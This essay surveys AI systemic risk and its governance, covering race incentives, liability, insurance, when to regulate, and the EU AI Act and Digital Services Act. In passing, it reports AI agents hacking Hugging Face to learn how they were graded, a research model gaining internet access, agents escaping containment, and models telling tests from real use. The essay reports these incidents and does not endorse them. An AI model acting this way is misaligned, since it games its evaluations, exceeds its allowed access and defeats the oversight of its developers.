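In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' attitude to risk did not fully explain who chose it. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. The experiment can't show how people treat risks to others, because the risk fell only on the person who took it.

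### What have companies done under pressure?

Commercial pressure weakened safety in the Uber crash of 2018. The engineers who switched off the self-driving car's emergency brake were worried about competitors and, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. Uber settled with the victim's family, suspended its road tests and sold the unit in 2020, but the prospect of such consequences had not been enough to keep the engineers from switching off the brake.

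AI developers have also tied their safety promises to what competitors do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A unilateral commitment applies whatever competitors do, and in the two-company game such promises do not last. The change fits the race argument, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for it.

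Competition does not always stop developers from slowing down. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. But both pauses were short, and a company has its own reasons to keep a model from escaping its control. They show that a leading developer can accept a delay of about two weeks, which is much less time than it might take to study a model's effects on jobs or public debate.

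### Can reputation and competition reward caution?

Customers sometimes reward the more careful company, and a model of an AI development race can include this. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and progress more slowly, while those who don't may suffer a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out which developers ignored safety and refuse to buy their products.

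For example, suppose two companies share a market worth 10 in proportion to their speed, and safety procedures cost 1. If both follow the procedures, each gets 5 − 1 = 4. If only one skips them and works 1.5 times as fast as the other, it gets 6, unless customers find out, in which case it gets nothing. Skipping the procedures is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is below one-third. A large extra prize for finishing first would raise that threshold.

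Competition can spread safety features that customers value and can check. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data, which gives other developers a reason to offer the same protection. Safety policies have spread too. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, although most such measures remain voluntary. Reputation does less to prevent harm to people other than the customer. An employer may never learn that its hiring tool rejects the same people as other employers' tools, and it has little reason to pay for a different one.

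The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Harms of AI* (2021) that unregulated AI could damage privacy, wages and political debate, and that promoting competition may not be enough to prevent this. One reason is that data about one person often reveals something about others. If your friends share their location and shopping habits, a company can guess yours, so your own data is worth less to it and you gain little by keeping it private. People then share too much, and a new competitor that collects data the same way doesn't solve the problem.

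He also argues that companies can automate too much. Suppose a company pays a worker $25 an hour, the worker's next-best job would produce $18 of value an hour, and a machine costs $22 an hour. The company saves $3 an hour by using the machine, but society spends $22 to free up labour worth $18, losing $4. Fiercer competition would only increase the pressure to save the $3.

Acemoglu wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or large. He attributes them to how companies currently develop and use AI, not to the technology itself, so he favours both regulation and policies that redirect research.

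### When would liability work?

Legal liability could solve the problem of the $20 million safety test. If the developer had to pay for the whole $10 billion accident, it would run the test, because the test would save it $100 million in expected damages. Regulators would not have to know which test to order, which is an advantage because developers usually know much more about their models than regulators do.

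But liability works only if the developer expects to pay for most of the harm. When each person loses little or can't tell what caused the loss, few victims sue. If successful claims cover only a tenth of the damage, the developer expects the test to save $10 million in damages and $5 million in lost business, which is still less than the test costs. In principle, courts could award ten times the damage in the cases that succeed, but they would need a good estimate of how many cases never reach them.

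Liability is also harder to apply when several companies contribute to a harm. In 1980, California's highest court allowed women whose mothers had taken the drug DES to claim damages in proportion to each manufacturer's market share, because the women could not prove which company's pills had harmed them. That worked for a known group of victims and an almost identical product. It is much harder to divide responsibility for a loss of trust in public information among AI developers, social media platforms and the people who post. Schön and colleagues describe a similar problem for environmental harm, where researchers may be able to measure the total but can't attribute it to one model or company. A pollution tax avoids this problem because it only requires measuring each company's emissions.

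Some losses also exceed the assets of the company that caused them. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of such a loss is worth at most $10 million to it. The largest technology companies could pay $10 billion in damages, but none could pay for a severe financial crisis.

Many systemic risks would not lead to a successful liability claim. If law firms stop training juniors because AI does the work more cheaply, no product is defective and no firm has broken a duty to the people it didn't hire, so even unlimited damages would have no effect.

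### Insurance against correlated losses

Governments could require developers to insure themselves, as most drivers must. An insurer that would have to pay for the $10 billion accident could charge $100 million less for a model that had passed the test, which would again make the test worthwhile, regardless of the developer's own assets. Owners of American nuclear plants already must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. But the law also limits the owners' liability, so the industry does not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

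Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a given year, expects to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the clients use the same AI model, and it has a 1 percent chance each year of failing for everyone at once, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century, so it needs far more money in reserve. In late 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

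## Should governments act before the evidence is clear?

Governments can step in where competition, courts and insurers do not correct harm, but they also have to decide when. In early 2023, a rule about AI and entry-level jobs would have been based on guesswork. By mid-2026, young people's employment had already fallen, and economists with payroll records for millions of American workers still disagreed about why.

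In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) described a problem he called the dilemma of control. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows yet what it will do to society. By the time its effects are visible, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes this as a conflict between knowledge and control. The effects become clear only as people build products with the technology, use them widely and arrange their work around them, and each of these steps makes the technology harder to change.

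Suppose three of a city's 300 employers try the same hiring tool. Banning it would cause little disruption, but there is hardly any harm to measure, because an applicant it rejects can still apply to the other 297. Ten years later, 290 employers use the tool, and researchers can show that it rejects the same people at all of them. By then, a ban would be more disruptive because most of those employers have dismissed the staff who used to read applications.

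Early evidence of a systemic risk can even point the wrong way, as a trial with few drivers would have done in Braess's network.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could reverse or correct cheaply, so that they could still control a technology after it had spread. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. In his case studies, he traced the loss of control to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling connect his work with incrementalism, which means moving in small steps and checking the results of each.

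### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the same term but stresses the second danger, that the evidence may arrive too late. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the report's release in July, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urging leaders to act without delay (United Nations, 2026). The two reports are not independent, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel. Neither recommends particular policies.

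The UN panel also found that dozens of governance instruments already exist, but that their effectiveness in practice is rarely measured. Governments therefore lack evidence about the remedies as well as the risks.

More time won't necessarily fill these gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December 2026, distinguishes risk, where people can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from uncertainty, where they can't. For example, researchers may know that a model can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks will occur across an economy.

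### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some use of AI will cause a harm of 100. A rule adopted now would cost 4 and prevent all of the harm. If the government waits, it will learn for certain whether the harm is coming, but the rule will still cost 4 and will prevent only half the harm.

| | No harm coming (90%) | Harm coming (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
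| Wait, then act if necessary | 0 | 4 + 50 = 54 | 5.4 |
| Never act | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Acting now is cheaper on average, even though nine times out of ten the rule will turn out to have been unnecessary. But if a late rule could still prevent 80 percent of the harm, waiting would cost only 0.1 × (4 + 20) = 2.4. In general, waiting is better when the share of the harm that a late rule can prevent is greater than

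1 − c(1 − p)/(pH)

where c is the cost of the rule, p the probability of the harm and H its size. With these numbers, the share is 64 percent.

Whether to act now also depends on how likely the harm is. If a late rule could prevent half the harm, acting now would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were above 7.4 percent. That threshold falls to 4 percent if a late rule could prevent none of it, and rises to about 17 percent if it could prevent 80 percent. Two officials who agree that the chance is 10 percent can therefore disagree about whether to act now, because one of them thinks a late rule could still prevent most of the harm.

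The risks in earlier sections differ greatly in this respect. The ratings below are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Risk | What could a government still save by acting later? |
|---|---|
| Trading programs that all sell at once | Often a lot, if prices recover and exchanges can cancel trades, as in 2010 |
| Pricing software that keeps prices high | Future overcharging, but rarely the money that customers have already lost |
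| Too few trainees | Little for several years, because experience takes time to build |
| Rare material disappearing from training data | Nearly everything if somebody kept the originals, and very little if nobody did |
| People losing influence over their institutions | Perhaps nothing, if those who would have to act no longer can |

US regulators introduced new trading curbs after the flash crash, and that delay was tolerable because most of the losses were temporary. An archive of text written before 2022 would cost little and make waiting safer, even if nobody ever needed it.

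### Gathering evidence without using it as an excuse

Waiting helps in the example because the truth comes out by itself, which often doesn't happen in practice. If nobody studies the problem, a government that waits may learn nothing.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell support using evidence but argue that demanding too much of it before any regulation leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay rules. The three researchers conclude that the first aim of AI policy should be to help people find and study the risks.

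The feared harms of tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be real, so those cases can't show how often early fears are wrong. In the 1990s, the US government restricted encryption software because it expected criminals to use it to hide. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so a higher standard of proof might have helped in that case.

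*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it. Governments could monitor harm after release, protect outside researchers who test models, and require developers to disclose more about their safety practices.

In the worked example, suppose monitoring costs 0.5 and detects the harm early enough to prevent 80 percent of it. The expected cost is 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9, which is lower than the cost of acting now. But if monitoring misses the harm half the time, and the full harm of 100 then occurs, the expected cost rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 100) = 6.7. A government that relies on weak monitoring could therefore do worse than one that acts at once.

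Governments also have to respond to what they find. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptics used to promise to take AI takeover seriously once they saw clear warning signs, such as AI agents escaping containment and AI solving major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that some people just name a new sign. His examples concern takeover rather than damage to markets or institutions, but a regulator could move its threshold in the same way. One safeguard is to announce in advance which finding will trigger which rule.

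Rules also need people who can enforce them, and *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start building that capacity now. It assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and notes that the necessary institutions would take years to build. Hiring inspectors early doesn't commit a government to any particular rule, but a government without inspectors may be unable to use good evidence when it arrives.

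### The case for patience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that society has time to adapt. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its economic effects will probably unfold over decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

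They treat inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through society as separate steps. A breakthrough can speed up the first step without speeding up the others. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because they first had to rearrange their buildings, work and training.

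Mistakes also slow adoption where they have serious consequences. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of no use for an early warning.

Adoption figures can exaggerate how much people rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

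They conclude from this that governments should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They recommend early warning systems, stronger defences against cyberattacks, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. Most of these measures would help even if they have misjudged AI's future. In the earlier example of accumulating damage, doubling the rate of repair kept society below the point of collapse even though AI did the same amount of damage each year.

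They are much more sceptical of nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread, so such limits would be hard to enforce. Limits could also create a systemic risk. If fewer companies are allowed to offer models, more products will depend on each model, and a weakness in one model will expose every product that uses it. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

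The OECD essay also favours resilience, which it breaks down into reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the capacity to adapt. Limiting spread suits systemic risk in the narrow sense especially well, because a trading pause or a bank's extra capital can stop a chain of losses whatever started it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) says that slow adoption does not protect against misuse. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it can use AI well, but an attacker doesn't have to persuade an organisation to change. For misuse, the paper's argument depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

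Kapoor and Narayanan revised more of their view after a series of incidents that summer. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing models, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

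They still think dangerous behaviour will become visible before it does serious harm, and they count the incidents as support because the agents did little damage and were bad at hiding their traces. This is somewhat reassuring about loss of control, but it is less relevant to harm that builds up across a profession or a market, where there may be no incident to notice.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) says that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write that they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will still limit how fast society changes. They now call for "dramatic institutional change" and want resilience to become central. In their first tests, AI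 agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

Other people think the exception is close. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), the AI safety researcher Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. If he is right, a late rule might prevent almost none of the harm, and even a fairly small probability of that harm would justify acting now.

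### Is adoption still slow?

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows 11-fold to 64-fold in two years. Companies' use of AI has grown much more slowly. According to the OECD essay, the share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose 2.3-fold, from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025.

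These measures have different units, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the claim that abilities can advance faster than use. Individuals have adopted chatbots faster than firms have. In February, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and in July the UN panel counted over a billion users of conversational AI.

Slow average adoption of AI is less reassuring about systemic risks than about the economy as a whole, because these risks can emerge while average adoption is still low. In the smallest German petrol markets, two stations using pricing software were enough to raise margins. AI-generated text spread to roughly a quarter of web pages in less than four years. Employers can also stop hiring trainees before adopting AI, because they expect it to do the work.

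A review of *AI as Normal Technology* in the law journal Jotwell similarly argues that the case for patience doesn't extend to laws about harm that generative AI is already causing, such as deepfakes, displaced workers or environmental damage. For these, a regulator needs to know how fast AI is spreading in a particular market or institution, which national averages don't show.

### Rules can backfire too

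The precautionary principle, in its common form, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protecting people from serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because regulation carries risks of its own. If governments must avoid every step that might do serious harm, they may neither allow a technology nor ban it. He argued that people think the principle gives an answer because they notice some dangers and overlook others. He accepted a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes, as long as governments also consider its costs.

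Self-driving cars show how precaution can do harm. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to them because the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 injury crashes a year in a city, and self-driving cars would cause 80 percent fewer over the same distance. If self-driving cars could take over half the driving, each year of delay would mean 400 extra injury crashes. But a good safety record can't rule out a software fault that stops every self-driving car in the city at once. Limiting how many cars may run the same software version would address that risk without banning the cars.

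Rules can also protect the companies they were meant to restrain. A $2 million annual audit takes 0.02 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half from one that earns $4 million. If smaller developers give up, customers have fewer models to choose from, which makes monoculture worse. Lawmakers can exempt smaller developers, as the AI Act's compute threshold does for some duties, but then their products may do harm that nobody checks for.

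Early rules are also more likely to aim at the wrong thing. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers have tried to cover predictive and generative AI with one set of rules, though the two technologies are very different. Generative AI is a poor target for regulation because it can do many things and people can easily adapt it. It is also harder to evaluate than predictive AI, and responsibility for it is spread among many companies.

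Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of the same problem. A law that labels all AI in hiring "high-risk" covers both a program that rejects applicants and one that converts scanned forms into text. A law that makes the developer of a general model responsible for every use requires something the developer can't do, because nobody knows all the uses in advance. And if a law treats all decisions made without human involvement alike, companies have no reason to invent better ways of supervising AI.

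In the worked example, a badly aimed early rule that prevents only half the harm has an expected cost of 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 9, compared with 5.4 for waiting. An early rule has to prevent at least 86 percent of the harm to be as good as waiting.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warn of a political danger in their May essay. If models with dangerous abilities become widely available within months, a government that relies on nonproliferation may have to keep tightening its controls, from licences for new models to limits on what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan want a higher standard of justification for measures that restrict people who have done no harm, respond to harm that is only predicted, or bypass the normal lawmaking process.

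They acknowledge a weakness in their own remedy. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has been bad at providing them. Restricting a few companies is easier, because the executive can often do it alone. If a government rejects restrictions in favour of resilience but doesn't pay for it, it is only waiting.

### What a risk calculation leaves out

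Margot Kaminski, another legal scholar, argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating harm from AI as a risk to manage is a choice with consequences. Under this approach, regulators usually try to make a technology safe enough to use, and rarely ask whether people should use it at all. Risk regulation works best for harm that people can measure, and it can make a political decision look technical. It also does little to compensate people who are harmed.

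The worked example has all of these faults. Someone had to set the harm at 100, and the total doesn't show who suffers it. It could be a small loss for everyone or the exclusion of a few people from every job in their field. An expected cost doesn't distinguish between the two, although Creel and Hellman would say that the excluded applicants deserve a justification. The table also has no option to keep the technology out of, say, criminal sentencing for reasons unrelated to how often it makes mistakes.

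These objections limit what the calculation can settle, but it can still show whether delay is likely to cause large losses. Voters and legislatures have to decide which losses count and whether some uses are unacceptable whatever their benefits.

### Making the rule reversible

Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible applies to laws as much as to technology. Suppose the rule in the worked example costs 1 before the government learns whether harm is coming and 3 afterwards. A government that acts now and repeals the rule if it learns that no harm is coming has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, compared with 4 for a permanent rule and 5.4 for waiting. Even if it fails to repeal an unnecessary rule half the time, the expected cost is only 2.65.

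A rule with an expiry date lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. That suits measures such as reporting requirements, which companies can stop following the day after the rule lapses. It works less well for a rule that makes companies rebuild their products, because they spend most of the money at the start and can't recover it when the rule ends. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to delay compliance until the rule lapses. Large companies that the rule protects from smaller competitors may lobby to renew it, so legislators would need independent evidence about its effects before the vote.

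## How has the law turned systemic risk into duties?

The European Union acted before researchers had settled most of these disputes. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The Act's legal definition of "systemic risk" matches neither the narrow nor the broad sense that researchers use.

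### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes, contains three tests:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
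- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and then to their customers.

A model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than any earlier model would probably pass all three tests. The last test mostly describes a common shock, in which many products share one model's flaw, although it sounds like contagion.

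Recitals explain a law but create no duties of their own. *Recital 110*, on systemic risk, is broader than the law's definition of the term. It mentions disruption of critical sectors, false or discriminatory content, and the danger that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city".

### Which developers have to act?

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which INNOQ's *Article 55* summarises and the text of the *EU AI Act* sets out in more detail. The developer must:

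- evaluate the model with standardised methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model against cyberattacks.

The Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In practice, the amount of computation matters most. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

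training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. A model with 100 billion parameters stays just below the threshold with 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10²⁴ operations) and exceeds it with 20 trillion (1.2 × 10²⁵).

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues support this approach and read the Act to mean that an advanced model with nearly perfect safeguards should be exempt from the extra duties. They also warn that the threshold could cover a huge model that hardly anyone uses and miss a smaller one that runs in critical infrastructure.

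### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how a developer should assess a risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted and the EU released in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Hacker and colleagues report that some participants in the drafting wanted the Code to focus on extreme dangers. Others wanted equal attention to fundamental rights, where harm might come sooner but companies would find the cost of compliance harder to predict.

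The compromise starts with five broad types of risk, which correspond to the harms in the Act's definition. It then singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

These risks mostly concern what one model can do. A developer can test whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, break into a computer or evade supervision. Manipulation is closer to a societal harm because it could affect what many people believe, but a developer can also measure how persuasive a single model is.

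Much of the research concerns harms that these tests would miss, such as pricing programs keeping each other's prices high, hiring tools all rejecting the same people, or a shortage of experienced lawyers.

The Code leaves some room for such problems. It treats compounding effects, speed and difficulty of reversal as features that can contribute to systemic risk, and developers must consider all five broad types when they look for risks beyond the four. But Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect route will draw much attention to discrimination, hallucinations or environmental damage.

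Lawyers also disagree about what signing the Code achieves. Hacker and colleagues write that developers who follow it benefit from a presumption that they comply with the Act. Schwab and colleagues reply that only official European standards create that presumption, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. On their reading, developers can use the Code as evidence of compliance but not as a guarantee. activeMind.legal notes that developers who follow neither a code nor a standard have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

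### What makes a risk "specific" to advanced models?

Much depends on the word "specific" in the definition, which Hacker and colleagues say has at least three possible readings.

Under one reading, a risk is systemic only if its whole category exists only in the most advanced models. Almost no risk would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or produce disinformation.

Another compares the level of risk, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose an older model creates a 1 percent chance of an attack that does 1,000 units of damage, and the newest model creates a 5 percent chance. The expected damage rises from 10 units to 50, so the increase is specific to the newest model. If both models create a 5 percent chance, the expected damage is 50 units either way and the risk does not qualify, however serious it is.

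Under the broadest reading, a risk qualifies if the capability behind it is one that advanced models have, even if older models have it too. Hallucinations could therefore qualify, because the capability behind them is writing text.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the generous reading but think the comparison of risk levels is the correct reading of current law. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to computation and benchmark results, and the AI Office's guidelines assume that these capabilities go beyond ordinary text generation. This is awkward for anyone worried about monoculture, because the errors that customers can least escape by switching models, those that every generation makes equally often, are also the hardest to count as systemic under the Act.

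A model can also stop being among the most advanced when a better one comes out, even if just as many hospitals and banks still rely on it. The fixed computing threshold reduces this problem, since the amount of computing used to train a model doesn't shrink as the model ages, but its developer could argue that the presumption should no longer apply.

### A threshold based on users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, takes a different approach. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It doesn't define systemic risk. Instead, Article 34 lists four groups of risks that these companies must assess:

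- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm linked to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The companies also have to examine how the design of their services contributes, including the algorithms that recommend content.

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
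| Who has the extra duties | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Platforms and search engines with 45 million EU users |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ training operations | Number of users |
| Meaning of systemic risk | A definition with three tests | An open list of risks |
| Effect on the EU market | Required | Not required |
| Kind of spread | From a model into products built on it | Among users |

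Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA captures systemic risk better. A platform's duties don't depend on how advanced its technology is, so an old platform with many users remains covered. The DSA also doesn't require an effect on the market, a test that is awkward to apply to damage to elections or human dignity. They recommend reading "market" broadly enough to include the rights that EU law protects within it, but they would rather drop the requirement.

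The DSA has weaknesses too. Some scholars, cited by Hacker and colleagues, object that an open list leaves room for political pressure and lets platforms negotiate over what it means. It can also be unclear whether a company has to assess its recommendation algorithm, the whole platform or the wider online world. And a chatbot that isn't part of a large platform or search engine falls outside these rules, even if it misleads many people.

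The overlap between the two laws creates another gap. If a very large platform builds a model into its service, the AI Act generally presumes that the DSA assessment covers the model's systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues think the assessment can do this only if the company assesses the model and the platform together. A search engine can show a model's rare error to many people by putting it above the results of a popular query, and a test of the model alone would not reveal that risk.

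### Discrimination, hallucinations and the environment

All three of these meet Hacker and colleagues' own four criteria for systemic risk, but the laws treat them differently.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered explicitly | Covered, in their view |
| Hallucinations | Covered on very large platforms and search engines, for example if they mislead voters | Doubtful |
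| Environmental damage | Arguably covered, through harm to health and rights | Covered, in their view |

For discrimination, it is again hard to tell whether the risk is specific to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased, though implicit bias rose with size in some model families. They conclude that the risk qualifies partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. This is a good reason to worry, but it depends on how many people use a model rather than on what the model can do, so an older model with as many users could do the same harm.

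Hallucinations fit the Act even less well, because newer models generally produce fewer of them. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. They suggest that advanced models might still do more harm overall, because their false statements are more convincing. For example, if people believed a quarter of an older model's 40 false statements and half of a newer model's 29, the newer model would mislead them 14 or 15 times instead of ten. But nobody can assume that belief rises this much, and whether newer models do more harm probably depends on the use.

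Environmental damage qualifies more easily as a systemic risk because the largest models generally need the most energy and water. On this reading, the Act covers an advanced model's electricity use more clearly than its false statements.

### The case for a narrow scope

A narrow rule has practical advantages, and Hacker and colleagues accept several of them. Developers can use a computing threshold to judge in advance whether they are likely to be covered. The threshold also spares smaller companies costs they could hardly afford and lets officials concentrate on the most likely sources of serious harm. Officials need to be selective because the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

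Duties to prevent systemic risk may also be unfair to developers. A developer can test whether its model helps with a cyberattack, but before release it can't know whether most employers will choose the same hiring tool. Fining it for failing to prevent that would punish it for other people's decisions. Vague duties also give officials a lot of power over questions that voters might expect their representatives to decide, such as what counts as damage to public debate.

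Hacker and colleagues propose separating what counts as systemic risk from who has duties to address it, two questions that the Act mixes together. The law could define systemic risk broadly and state openly that, for practical reasons, only certain developers have the duties in Article 55. That would remove the suggestion that older models can't cause systemic harm. It would not by itself protect anyone from such harm, because some other company or authority would still need a duty to look for it.

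### Lawful products that change society together

In 2026, *Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argued that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems that rank, recommend and nudge.

If every large online shop uses AI to decide which products customers see first, sellers may, over several years, come to depend more on how the software ranks them than on price or quality. A foreign company that ranks badly may be shut out of the market almost as effectively as by a trade barrier. Yet a regulator would have no breach to punish, because each ranking is legal, and no customer would suffer an obvious injury.

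Kommerskollegium wants the EU to recognise collective risks under the AI Act and the DSA, give supervisors better access to data and improve the tools for assessing risk. It doesn't ask for new legislation. These proposals resemble the public monitoring that Smuha borrowed from environmental law. The claim that collective effects fall outside EU rules is a little too strong, because the DSA already requires the largest platforms to assess harm to civic discourse and well-being, even if the content is legal. The claim is more convincing for smaller services and for effects that build up across many companies.

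### Few other countries bind developers

Schwab and colleagues compared the rules on general-purpose AI up to July 30, 2026, in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They looked at risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

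Sixteen jurisdictions had some provision for assessing systemic risk. Only the EU and South Korea had binding duties in force that applied to model developers across the whole economy. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted such duties but not passed them. Elsewhere, governments mostly gave the task to public authorities, which watched for risks after release. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions required anyone to share the assessment with a named authority, so a regulator trying to assess the combined risk from several companies would often lack the documents.

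The comparison is probably biased toward the EU, because Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act. They also studied the written rules but not whether anyone follows them. A separate review, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), similarly found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

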